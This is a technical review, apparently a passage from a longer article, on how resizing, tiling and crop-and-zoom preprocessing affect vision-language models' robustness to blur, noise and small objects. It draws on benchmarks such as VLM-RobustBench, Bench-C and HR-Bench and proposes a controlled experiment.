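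Resampling may not be the cause of these losses. The researchers suggest that interpolation changes the statistics of the patches, so that they no longer match what the encoder learned. The elastic transform helps test this because it warps the picture like a sheet of rubber and has to interpolate pixels at every strength. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 each lost only 0.8 points at the mildest strength, but more than 25 at the strongest. The pixels move farther at the strongest setting, which suggests that distorted objects cause most of the loss.

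Flipping an image involves no interpolation and preserves its pixel values, its size and, in all four model families, the number of tokens. Preprocessing therefore cannot explain why a vertical flip lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points and a horizontal flip by 6.9. But these figures may overstate the models' weakness. A horizontal flip mirrors any text and can change the correct answer from "left" to "right", so the benchmark may have marked some correct descriptions of the flipped image as wrong.

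### Models that hardly use the image

Losses on MMMU-Pro were much smaller. The strongest "upsample" lowered the nine models' scores by 5.6 to 12.7 points, but there was little room for a larger drop, because removing the image altogether reduced scores by only 11.9 points on average. For many of these questions, the models relied on the text or guessed.

Qwen3-VL-4B is the extreme case. Its accuracy on unaltered MMMU-Pro images was 31.5%, and 99 of the 133 settings raised it. The researchers take this as a sign that the model makes little use of the image on this test, even though its average loss makes it look perfectly robust.

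Qwen3-VL-8B shows the same effect. Its reasoning version scored 50.0% on unaltered images and lost 23.1 points to the strongest "upsample", while the version that answers directly scored 35.2% and lost 8.9. The two versions ended up almost level, at 26.9% and 26.3%, although the losses alone would make reasoning look harmful to robustness. The reasoning version had gained more from the image, and lost that advantage when the image was degraded.

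VLM-RobustBench tries to correct for this by dividing each loss by how much the image contributes to the model's score. By this measure, the average alteration destroyed 24.2% of the image's contribution for Gemma 3 on MMMU-Pro. The correction is useful on MMBench, where the image contributes a lot. On MMMU-Pro the divisor is small, so a few questions can change the result considerably, and two settings appear to destroy more than 100% of the contribution for Qwen3-VL-4B.

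### Severities set in source pixels

The benchmark specifies blur in source pixels and applies the same values to images of every size. Its strongest Gaussian blur has a radius of 2.5 pixels, which in common software is the standard deviation. With the formula from the section on LLaVA-1.5, we can calculate how wide this blur is, in the vertical direction, when it reaches each encoder:

| Image (pixels) | Gemma 3 | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
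|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, 400×300 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| Photograph, 1600×1200 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A4 page, 1654×2339 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The InternVL figures are for up to 12 tiles of 448 pixels. The blur on the small photograph is more than four times as wide in InternVL3.5 as in Qwen3-VL, but on the A4 page it is widest in Qwen3-VL.

Difficulty depends more on the size of the source image than on these widths, because the objects grow and shrink along with the blur. In a 300-pixel-high photograph, a pattern of 50 stripes from top to bottom repeats every 6 pixels, and the strongest blur leaves 3% of its contrast. In a 1200-pixel-high version, the stripes repeat every 24 pixels, and the same blur leaves 81%. This difference arises before any model resizes the image. An average over images of different sizes therefore combines mild and severe losses of contrast.

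Shrinking a large scan weakens the noise in it. If the model instead enlarges the image, as Gemma 3 does with a 400×300 photograph, the noise stays nearly as strong and becomes coarser, because each noisy source pixel spreads over two or three pixels in each direction in the encoder's input.

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor. The usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √(x/c) to a pixel of brightness x, where c is the setting. The strongest setting here is c = 5, so the standard deviation for a mid-grey pixel is √(0.5/5), or 0.32. That is three times the standard deviation of the strongest Gaussian noise, which may be why shot noise appears among the most harmful alterations and Gaussian noise does not.

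Other settings are also in absolute pixels. For example, the benchmark adds borders 10, 30 or 60 pixels wide and prints text over the image in 24-, 48- or 72-pixel type. The largest type is almost a quarter of the height of a 300-pixel-high photograph but only 3% of the height of the A4 page.

### Why gaps between families do not isolate preprocessing

Downsampling at 0.15 leaves 2.25% of the source pixels, while pixelation at 0.2 leaves 4%, nearly twice as many, and displays each as a flat square. Yet every family lost between 23% and 33% more points with pixelation than with downsampling. The difference probably comes from the hard edges of the squares, which act as false detail that a smoothly resized image doesn't have, rather than from missing detail. If so, at least part of the loss from pixelation comes from the networks, though a poor filter could add to it by aliasing the image before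 drawing the squares.

The size of the images the models received is also unclear here. If the software leaves a downsampled image small, a 400×300 photograph arrives as 60×45 pixels, and Qwen3-VL would encode it as two tokens unless a minimum size applied. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL did very badly on images of about that size. But Qwen3-VL lost only 4.9 points here, the least of the four families. Either the benchmark's software or Qwen's minimum-size rule probably enlarged the images again before they reached the encoder.

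InternVL3.5 lost about twice as much as Qwen3-VL to both alterations, perhaps partly because of its tiling. At the strongest setting, each square in a pixelated image is 5 source pixels wide. In a 400×300 photograph, InternVL3.5 enlarges each square to 22 encoder pixels wide, so some of its 14-pixel patches contain a single flat colour. In Qwen3-VL, a 16-pixel patch covers about three squares across and three down, and their average still resembles a small piece of a photograph.

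The other two families fit this account. Like InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 enlarges small photographs, and both lost more than 11 points to pixelation and more than 12 to shot noise. The original Molmo limits enlargement, and if Molmo2 does the same, the two families that enlarge small images least also lost the least to downsampling, pixelation and shot noise.

However, these are only four families, and they also differ in their encoders, language models and training images. For instance, InternVL3.5's training on compressed images may help to explain its small loss on JPEGs. Differences in preprocessing also don't obviously explain why heavy compression changed Gemma 3's answer from right to wrong on 4.3% of the questions, compared with 2.3% or less for every other model.

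Comparing models within a family does not separate the causes either. The three InternVL3.5 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost between 12.7 and 13.2 points under the strongest pixelation, so the size of the language model evidently matters little here. The three models share the same preprocessing and have similar training, and either could have caused the loss. Separating the two requires changing the preprocessing of a single model.

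### Why stronger glass blur did less harm

VLM-RobustBench also reports how often a stronger setting of an alteration lowered a model's score less than a weaker one. This happened at least once in 30.2% of model-alteration pairs on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The paper argues that these reversals reflect the models' true behaviour, because fixed random seeds make every run repeatable. But each repeat uses the same few hundred questions, so the reversals could still be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

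If an alteration has no effect, its three scores are in random order, and five of the six possible orders count as a reversal (ties make this somewhat less likely). Even at the highest strength, a quarter of the combinations on MMBench and half of those on MMMU-Pro lowered the score by no more than 1 point. Chance could therefore account for up to about 21 of the 30 percentage points of reversals on MMBench and 41 of the 56 on MMMU-Pro.

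Glass blur is different, because its effect is large and goes the same way in every family. The table gives the losses on MMBench for the three families with complete figures:

| Glass blur setting (pixels) | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 1.3 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

Molmo2's average loss also fell, from 6.9 points at the lowest setting to 6.1 at the highest.

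Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. ImageNet-C produces it by blurring the image slightly, swapping each pixel with a random neighbour and blurring the result again. The swaps make edges ragged and scatter specks along them. ImageNet-C increases both the blur and the swap distance with severity, while the parameters listed for *VLM-RobustBench* change only the width of the blur.

If the swaps stay the same, a stronger blur removes more of the specks they create. The specks vary almost independently from one pixel to the next, so blurring averages them out like noise. A Gaussian blur 0.5 pixels wide leaves about 64% of such noise, one of 0.9 pixels leaves 31%, and one of 1.3 pixels leaves 22%. The "high" setting then produces a slightly soft image with few specks, while the "low" setting produces a sharper image with many.

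This makes glass blur some of the best evidence in the benchmark for a weakness in the networks themselves. Blurring an image by 0.5 pixels and then by 1.2 has the same effect as blurring it once by 1.3. If only the final blur differed between the settings, anyone could make the strong version from the mild one, and the mild one would contain at least as much information. The additional 5 points that Gemma 3 lost on it would then come from the network's response to false detail. (The argument is not exact, because in the usual recipe the setting also controls the blur before the swaps.)

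Preprocessing can make the problem better or worse. When Gemma 3 shrinks a large scan, it removes many of the specks, as a stronger blur would. When it enlarges a 400×300 photograph, a speck one pixel wide becomes two to three encoder pixels wide, or more than four in InternVL3.5. Mild glass blur should therefore harm these models less on large images than on small ones.

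## Testing blur on fixed and dynamic encoders

Published tests of blur and noise mostly compare different models instead of changing the preprocessing of a single one.

### The Edge Reliability Gap study

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two models that need little memory: the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, with its weights reduced to 4 bits each, and the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2, with 16-bit weights. Erol says SmolVLM2 uses SigLIP-400M, an encoder with a fixed input size. Erol hypothesized that Qwen's dynamic resolution would partly compensate for blur, while a fixed encoder would lose fine detail more easily. But a fixed encoder can lose less accuracy to blur, as in the LLaVA-1.5 example, because resizing has already removed the finest detail.

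Both models answered 2,000 VQAv2 questions and wrote captions for 2,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. Qwen scored 55.6% on the questions and 91.0% on the captions, while SmolVLM2 scored 47.8% and 92.2%. Erol then took 100 images that both models had got right and blurred them with a 5×5-pixel Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels.

Each model got 97 of the 100 blurred images right, a drop of 3 points with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7. This result did not support the hypothesis, but the test was too small to rule it out. The models failed on different images, three each, so the standard error of the difference between their drops is √6/100, or 2.4 points. The test could easily have missed a true difference of 4 points.

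The blur was also milder than its setting suggests. A 5×5 filter cuts off the outer part of the bell curve, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3 pixels. Stripes 12 pixels apart keep about 80% of their contrast under this blur.

Most of the 100 images probably also came with an easy task, captioning. Both models had been right on 90.0% of the captions but only 38.2% of the questions, so a random draw from the items both got right would contain about 70 captions. Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared a single content word with the reference caption.

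Erol names three differences between the models that could have affected the result: size, numerical precision and architecture. To separate them, Erol ran two more versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 100 images:

| Model | Weights | Clean | Blurred | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16-bit | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16-bit | 81% | 77% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16-bit | 97% | 97% | 0 |
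| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit | 100% | 97% | 3 |

Erol takes this as tentative evidence that 4-bit weights make a model more sensitive to blur and that a larger language model makes it less sensitive. The choice of images could explain the effect of precision. Erol used images that the 4-bit model had got right, so blur could only lower its score, while the 16-bit version could gain correct answers as well as lose them. Both versions scored 97% on the blurred images.

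Erol does not report the image size that either encoder received. If SmolVLM2's software cut the images into tiles, the test did not compare a fixed design with a dynamic one.

### Other comparisons between models

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, tested LLaVA-1.5 and its successor LLaVA-NeXT, which uses tiles. Both versions had 7 billion parameters. The models had to name the main object in photographs from Pascal VOC, an object-recognition dataset, with seven kinds of noise, blur and snow:

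| Images | LLaVA-1.5 (fixed) | LLaVA-NeXT (tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.2 | 94.1 |
| Motion blur | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Defocus blur | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| Average of all seven corruptions | 87.4 | 87.3 |

Under corruption, LLaVA-NeXT lost 6.8 points on average and LLaVA-1.5 lost 2.8, which left their average scores level. On blurred images, LLaVA-NeXT, the tiled model, still scored slightly higher. Its larger average drop therefore reflects its lead on clean images, which disappeared under corruption.

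Chandhok and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise the objects from each encoder's features. These classifiers lost 6.0 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.6 for LLaVA-NeXT. These drops differ by 1.6 points, compared with 4.0 in the models' answers, so more than half of the apparent difference in robustness arises after the encoder, where preprocessing has no direct effect. The remaining 1.6 points could come from the tiles or from training, since the two models were trained on different data.

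Reading tests show even larger differences between models. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), blur hardly affected the Qwen models, but it raised the character error rate of DeepSeek-OCR, a model built for reading documents, to 111.8%. A rate above 100% means more errors than characters on the pages, so the model must have added text that was not there. Lost detail could trigger this, but the language model generates the extra text.

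*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared CLIP encoders at 224 and 336 pixels, using the same language model with each. An attack that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 lowered the VQAv2 score from 73.89 to 53.81 at 224 pixels, and from 70.00 to 28.60 at 336. With stronger attacks, which resolution did better depended on the task. In these adversarial attacks, a program searches for the changes that mislead the network most. It has more than twice as many pixels to change at 336, so the result does not apply to ordinary blur or noise.

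### One image in two configurations

No study appears to have tested one model under two preprocessing settings on both clean and corrupted images, though a wider search might find one. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it used only clean images.

At some image sizes, one more pixel changes the tiles or the grid of tokens. In one example, a one-pixel difference in height reduced the number of tiles in MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four to two, and the model's answer changed from "24" to "1".

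Lin and colleagues tested one-pixel resizes on seven models and four benchmarks. Resizes that changed the layout switched answers between right and wrong more often than resizes that didn't, by an average of 5.6 percentage points. To separate the effect of the layout from that of the pixels, they then forced the same image into both layouts in four of the models. Changing only the layout switched answers more often than changing only the image, by 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points.

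Many of these switches cancelled out. When both images in a pair used the layout with more tiles, accuracy rose by 3.0 points for MiniCPM, 2.0 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.7 for InternVL3. Qwen3-VL, whose token count grew by only 3.4%, did not improve.

After a change of layout, the model sometimes answered wrongly even though the text was still legible to it. Lin and colleagues examined 300 wrong answers that followed a layout change. They kept the same visual tokens and told the model what to read or where to look. In 178 cases, it then transcribed the answer completely.

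Further tests on LLaVA-NeXT suggest why. When the researchers blocked the language model's access to the tokens that covered the answer, its output changed in 82.1% of cases under the layout that had worked, but in only 38.5% under the layout that had failed. Both figures are after subtracting the effect of blocking unrelated tokens. Under the failing layout, the model relied less on the part of the image it needed. Preprocessing can therefore cause an error by changing how the language model uses the tokens, even if no detail is lost.

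### A controlled experiment

A test of corruption could use the same approach. It needs an open model with adjustable preprocessing, such as Qwen2.5-VL, and large photographs, for example of 1600×1200 pixels. One pixel limit leaves the photographs at full size, with 2,451 tokens each. A lower limit halves each side and leaves about 610. The model's weights, the questions and the prompts stay the same. The steps are:

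1. Save each image exactly as the encoder receives it, and record its size and the number of tokens.
2. Run the clean images at both sizes. The difference between the scores is the loss from resizing alone.
3. Corrupt the full-size images, let the software resize them, and run them at both sizes. This is how damage usually reaches a model in use.
4. Resize the clean images first and corrupt them afterwards, so that the damage has the same strength in encoder pixels at both sizes.
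5. Shrink the clean images to half size, enlarge them again, and run them at the higher limit. The model then gets the full number of tokens without the fine detail.

The record from step 1 would show, for example, whether "upsample" in *VLM-RobustBench* cropped the images. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 2 points when the resolution of page images rose from 144 to 216 dots per inch. The number of tokens hardly changed, because the service discarded the extra pixels. Without a record of the token counts, a tester might have concluded that finer detail lowers the model's accuracy.

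The file format also affects the results. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found that classifiers did significantly worse on the published ImageNet-C images, which are JPEG files, than on images with the same corruptions applied in memory. A tester should therefore pass the corrupted images directly to the model or save them in a lossless format.

Step 4 is necessary because benchmarks set severity in source pixels. For example, *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) uses motion blur of 5, 6 and 7 pixels. On the A4 page, LLaVA-1.5's preprocessing would shrink all three to one encoder pixel or less. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) dealt with a similar problem by resizing every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side before degrading it, since the same reduction does less harm to a larger image. But it used a nearest-neighbour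 filter, which adds aliasing.

Blur is harder than noise to match across image sizes. A blur of 3 encoder pixels covers twice as much of each object's width in a half-size image as in a full-size one, which makes the smaller image harder to interpret. A tester should therefore also blur the half-size images by 1.5 pixels, which covers the same share of each object as 3 pixels does at full size.

Step 5 separates the number of tokens from the amount of detail. NVIDIA matched image sizes for a similar reason when it tested its model without tiles. The padding test by Li and colleagues could not separate token count from detail because its extra tokens were blank.

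### The share due to preprocessing

If D₁ is the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images under the first setting and D₂ the drop under the second, then

share due to preprocessing = (D₁ − D₂)/D₁

The share is 0 if changing the setting makes no difference to the drop and 1 if it removes the whole drop. It is negative if the second setting makes the drop larger. It applies only to the two settings compared, so the same model can have a different share for another pair.

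The scores in this example are invented:

| Images | Full size | Half size |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88% | 85% |
| Noise of 0.20, added before resizing | 76% | 79% |
| Noise of 0.20, added after resizing | 76% | 72% |
| Noise of 0.10, added after resizing | not needed | 79% |

With noise added before resizing, the drop is 12 points at full size and 6 points at half size, so it is 50% smaller at half size.

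The other rows show that weaker noise explains the whole improvement in this example. Halving each side reduces noise of 0.20 to 0.10, and adding noise of 0.10 after resizing gives the same 79%. When noise of the same strength reaches the encoder at both sizes, the drops are 12 and 13 points, so the network handles noise no better in small images.

A high share does not always mean that a setting protects the model. Suppose blur lowered the score from 88% to 70% at full size and from 74% to 70% at half size. The share would be 78%, although the model would answer no more questions about blurred images correctly at half size than at full size. A tester should therefore report the scores on corrupted images next to the share.

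The number of questions limits the precision of such a test. *VLM-RobustBench* took 869 questions from MMBench. An accuracy of 88% on that many questions has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12/869), or 1.1 points. The difference between two drops involves four scores. If each score came from a separate set of questions, the difference would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and the 95% interval for the 6-point difference in the example would run from about 1 to 11 points.

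Using the same questions throughout reduces this error. If the drop differed between the two settings by one answer on 15% of the questions, the standard error would be 1.3 points. The interval for the share would still run from about 30% to 70%, even ignoring the uncertainty in D₁. A tester would need nearly 6,000 questions to reduce the standard error to half a point.

### What a drop in accuracy hides

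A drop of 6 points on 869 questions means 52 fewer correct answers. The model may have lost 52 correct answers and gained none, or lost 100 and gained 48. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bench-C benchmark to measure such changes.

Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks. Three small models answered each question under 19 corruptions at five severities. The researchers kept questions on which all three models' answers varied with severity, then favoured questions whose answers varied most and that were least similar to one another. This left 849 questions and 80,655 corrupted versions, on which they tested 13 other models. Questions about web pages, maps and charts make up a larger share of this set than of the original pool.

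Over all models and corruptions, the answers changed as follows:

| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.91% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.04% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.82% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.23% |

Corruption lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, but it changed whether the answer was correct in 16.9% of cases. It made five right answers wrong for every two wrong answers it made right.

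Sui and colleagues report that mild corruptions can raise accuracy while making the answers less reliable. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, though, each of the 13 models lost accuracy, from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy rises when a corruption leads a model to correct more answers than it gets newly wrong, but those corrections may be luck. If corruption makes a model choose another option at random, some of its wrong answers will become right.

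To detect less reliable answers, Sui and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to each option. They measured the gap between its confidence and the result:

C = |correct − p|

Here p is the probability of the chosen option, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the probability of the right option falls from 0.90 to 0.45 but is still the highest, accuracy does not change, but C rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

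Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) starts from the change in C with the sign reversed, so a negative score means less reliable answers. It subtracts a penalty if a model's confidence matches the results less well while its probabilities concentrate on fewer options, or if the match improves while the probabilities spread out.

When the answer stayed right, the average RAS was −0.019, so the loss of support was usually small. When a right answer became wrong, the average was −0.709. RAS therefore depends heavily on the same lost answers as accuracy does. It ranks the 13 models in almost the same order as the drop in accuracy does, and no model's rank differs by more than two places.

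The RAS ranking differs far more from a ranking by accuracy on corrupted images. Qwen2.5-VL ranks first by that accuracy, at 55.2%, but last by RAS. It also had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, so it had the most accuracy to lose.

Sui and colleagues chose questions on which models tend to change their answers, so these rates are higher than a tester should expect on ordinary benchmarks. They also kept each model's resizing the same, so the results do not show how many of the switches came from preprocessing. In the controlled experiment, a tester could count lost and gained answers separately at each size. If the half-size images gave fewer of both, the smaller drop in accuracy would come with steadier answers. If both counts rose, the model would be changing its answers more often, even if its accuracy looked more stable.

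## HR-Bench and models that crop and zoom

Cropping part of an image and enlarging it to the encoder's input size gives a small object more encoder pixels and more visual tokens without changing the model. If the model answers a question wrongly on the whole image but correctly on the crop, it had the knowledge to answer, and the object probably reached it at too small a scale the first time.

### Small objects in very large images

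*Divide, Conquer and Combine* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced HR-Bench because existing benchmarks used small images, averaging 530×518 pixels across 21 of them. HR-Bench has 200 images about 7,680 pixels long. Half of the questions ask about a single object, such as its colour or the text on it. The other half involve several objects and ask, for example, about their relative positions or about a map or chart.

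Wang and colleagues made the 4K set by cropping each 8K image around the objects in the question. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) points out that the crop contains all the information needed for the answer. An object has the same number of source pixels in both sets, but preprocessing shrinks it less in the 4K set. With LLaVA-1.5, an object 200 pixels wide shrinks to 9 pixels in the 8K image and 17 in the 4K one before it reaches the encoder.

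Each question has four options, and the model answers it four times, rotating the options each time. The 800 answers come from only 200 questions, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points.

The table compares scores from 2024 with later ones from *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* and *HiDe* (2025), which presents a method for zooming in on relevant regions. Random guessing scores 25%.

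| Model | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.1 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.8 | 62.8 |
| InternVL2-76B | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with HiDe | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with tools | 84.6 | 81.6 |
| Humans | 82.0 | 86.8 |

In 2024, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 hardly used the 8K images, scoring only 5 points higher with them than without any image. By late 2025, the best of these systems had roughly reached the human scores. Humans did worse on the 4K set than on the 8K set, although both contain the same evidence, so a gap of a few points between the sets may not mean much.

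### What happens when the answer is enlarged

The clearest test of cropping comes from Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. They marked the area containing the answer in 4,370 TextVQA questions and sorted the questions by the share of the image that this area covered. They then cut out the smallest square around the answer, enlarged it to the model's input size, and gave it to the model along with the original image. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the crop:

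| Model | Under 0.5% of the image | 0.5% to 5% | 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

For LLaVA-1.5, the crop added 31 points on the smallest answers and 6 on the largest. This is plausible given the size of the letters. A word 140 pixels wide and 28 high covers about 0.5% of an average TextVQA image. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the word to 10 pixels high, which leaves the strokes of an "e" 2.1 pixels apart, just above the sampling limit. In the crop, the same word is 67 pixels high.

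But besides enlarging the text, the crop shows the model which part of the image matters and removes other words it might have read instead. This may be why LLaVA-1.5 did better on cropped small answers than on cropped large ones. GPT-4o's 10-point gain on the smallest answers is also hard to attribute to reduced shrinking, because at high detail OpenAI's rule would keep an average TextVQA image at 94% of its original size.

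The HiDe results support the same conclusion. That study allowed Qwen3-VL up to 16,384 visual tokens per image. A 4032×3024 image needs about 11,900, so most 4K images probably reached the encoder without being shrunk, yet zooming still raised the 4K score by 4.2 points. A 7680×4320 image would need 32,400 tokens, so the software had to shrink it, and zooming raised the 8K score by 10.8 points. The detail that zooming restored could explain the larger gain on the 8K set, but not the gain on the 4K set.

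A tester could separate these effects by taking a second crop from the shrunken image. That crop would show the model where to look and remove clutter, but would not restore detail.

### Whether the model already attends to the right place

Zhang and colleagues used attention to test whether the models had failed to find the answer in the image or failed to read it. Attention is the weight that the language model gives each visual token as it begins its answer. They divided each token's attention for the actual question by its attention for a general request to describe the image. Then they compared the total of these ratios inside the area containing the answer with the average total for areas of the same size elsewhere in the image.

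In most layers of the four open models, the image area containing the answer received clearly more attention than average, whether or not the model answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can mostly locate the right area but cannot make out the detail. However, above-average attention does not prove that the model had singled out the right word.

They also developed ViCrop, which uses attention to choose crops automatically. It slides windows of several sizes over the attention map and selects the one that stands out most from its surroundings. ViCrop raised LLaVA-1.5's TextVQA score from 47.8 to 55.2, a little under half the gain from human-made crops, though the two sets of questions differ slightly. The model's score on GQA, which has mostly larger objects, hardly changed. Finding the crop took about 1.2 seconds on a graphics processor, and adding it to the input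 doubles the number of visual tokens.

Attention is less helpful when the target has almost disappeared from the shrunken image. On V\*Bench, whose images average 2246×1582 pixels, ViCrop raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 42.4 to 47.6 using the whole image's attention map. The score rose to 62.3 when ViCrop computed the map separately for blocks of less than 1024×1024 pixels, because the model could find many targets only after the area around them was enlarged.

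### An earlier test with image classifiers

In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues had already tested zooming on image classifiers. They made 324 versions of each image by combining 36 sizes with 9 crop positions, and counted a classifier as correct on an image if it labelled any version correctly. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 96.8% for ResNet-50 and from 56.2% to 90.0% for the older AlexNet.

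These figures are upper limits, because picking the right crop requires knowing the answer. By the paper's calculation, random guessing with 324 attempts would already score 32.4%. Still, AlexNet's gain suggests that many of its errors came from how the object was framed in the image.

### Guided search with V\*

A crop chosen by a human shows what a model could do, but in ordinary use something has to find the region. Wu and Xie (2023), in *V\**, built a system called SEAL that searches for missing objects in these steps:

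1. The answering model receives the whole image at 224×224 pixels. If this is not enough to answer the question, it lists the objects it needs.
2. A second model tries to locate the first object. It returns coordinates with a confidence score, and a heatmap of likely places.
3. If the confidence is high, the software crops the object and stops searching for it.
4. If neither the coordinates nor the heatmap gives a clear lead, the software asks the second model where such an object would probably be. It then makes a heatmap of that area.
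5. The software cuts the image into four pieces and repeats the search in each, starting with the most promising. It stops when it finds the object or the pieces become too small.
6. The answering model receives the crops and their coordinates, along with the question and the whole image.

The first step required special training because a model may otherwise guess. Wu and Xie created 100,000 examples in which an object was absent or smaller than 20×20 pixels, and trained the model to reply that it could not answer and to name what it needed.

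SEAL scored 75.4% on V\*Bench, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4V and 99.0% for humans. A similar model with the same training data but no search scored 45.0%. SEAL's successful searches averaged 4.65 steps, compared with 6.62 for the best unguided search, and each target took 6.0 seconds.

SEAL's gain was smaller on HR-Bench. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it scored 35.6% on the 8K set, only 3.5 points above LLaVA-1.5-7B, and it did slightly worse than LLaVA on questions about several objects. Wu and Xie had trained the search model on common objects in photographs and warned that it would need more training to handle documents and diagrams.

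### Divide, describe and combine with DC²

Wang and colleagues' own method, DC², needs no training. It describes the image piece by piece in words and uses the relevant descriptions to answer the question:

1. **Divide.** The software cuts the image into quarters, then cuts each quarter again, until a side is no longer than the encoder's input. It averages pieces that look nearly the same, to save time.
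2. **Describe.** The model describes each of the smallest pieces and lists the objects in it. It then describes the larger pieces with the help of the descriptions of their parts.
3. **Combine.** The software keeps an object only if it appears in the lists at two neighbouring levels, because a fragment of an object can lead the model to name something that isn't there. It stores the remaining objects and their locations in a memory.
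4. **Answer.** The software searches the memory for objects related to the question. The model describes the pieces that contain them, then answers using these descriptions and the whole image.

For a 7680×4320 image and a 336-pixel encoder, the published rule gives 256 pieces of 480×270 pixels if the software merges none of them.

Wang and colleagues based this design on an experiment in which they gave models written descriptions of the relevant objects. The descriptions helped about as much as a crop, but they included attributes such as colour, so they sometimes came close to stating the answer. The experiment shows that a model can use the missing information as text, but that information still has to come from the full-size image.

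DC² raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the 8K set from 32.1% to 39.5%, but only to 35.0% without the check on the object lists. The 26-billion-parameter InternVL-1.5 gained 5.7 points on questions about single objects but only 1.0 on questions about several. A description of one piece of an image gives little information about how far its contents are from those of another piece.

DC² is also slow. At its default setting, it processed 3.1 questions per minute with LLaVA-1.5-7B. With more aggressive merging, it matched SEAL's speed of 4.6 questions per minute and scored 36.5%.

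*ZoomEye* (2024) treats the image as a tree of progressively smaller crops and has the model search it. With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65.5% on questions about single objects in the 8K set, compared with 33.0% in Wang and colleagues' test without it. On questions about several objects, it scored 36.0%, compared with 31.3%. An encoder limited to 336 pixels can therefore identify small objects in an 8K image if it receives the right crops, but comparing objects remains difficult.

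### Models that zoom while reasoning

In 2025, developers began to train models to request crops themselves. *Thinking with images* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini as the company's first models to crop, zoom and rotate images while reasoning, without a separate search model. In one example, o3 detects that the writing in a photograph of a notebook is upside down, rotates the image, and crops it to the text. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

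Google added a similar feature, Agentic Vision, to Gemini 3 Flash. Doshi's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* explains that a model that processes an image only once has to guess if it misses a distant sign or a serial number. Agentic Vision lets the model write Python code to crop or mark the image and then examine the result. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images* notes that not every part of the feature worked automatically at launch.

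The open model *Thyme* (2025) also writes code to crop, resize and rotate images or adjust their contrast. Its instructions encourage this but don't require it. According to *InSight-o3* (2025), o3's behaviour is difficult to reproduce in open models because their reasoning is weaker.

Cropping restores lost detail only if the software crops the original file. If a service has already shrunk the upload to fit a size limit and crops the shrunken copy, the model receives a larger picture with no more detail.

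More reasoning can also raise scores when no cropping is reported. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists GPT-5 mini at 60.9% on the 8K set with minimal reasoning and 74.4% with high reasoning, and does not mark either score as using tools.

### Failures to look in the right place

With a fixed encoder, the detail was often lost before the model could use it. A model that can zoom can access the detail, but it must detect when a closer view is needed and choose the right region.

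Poor crops can lower accuracy. *Pay More Attention To Text In High-Resolution MLLMs* (2026) tested several zooming methods on ZoomBench, a set of questions about small regions of larger images. ViCrop lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 46.5% to 37.4%, while HiDe raised it to 52.3%. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) introduced ZoomBench, using a model to write the questions from small crops and human reviewers to check them against the full images. The answers should be visible at full size, so ViCrop's loss probably comes from how it selects or adds its crops.

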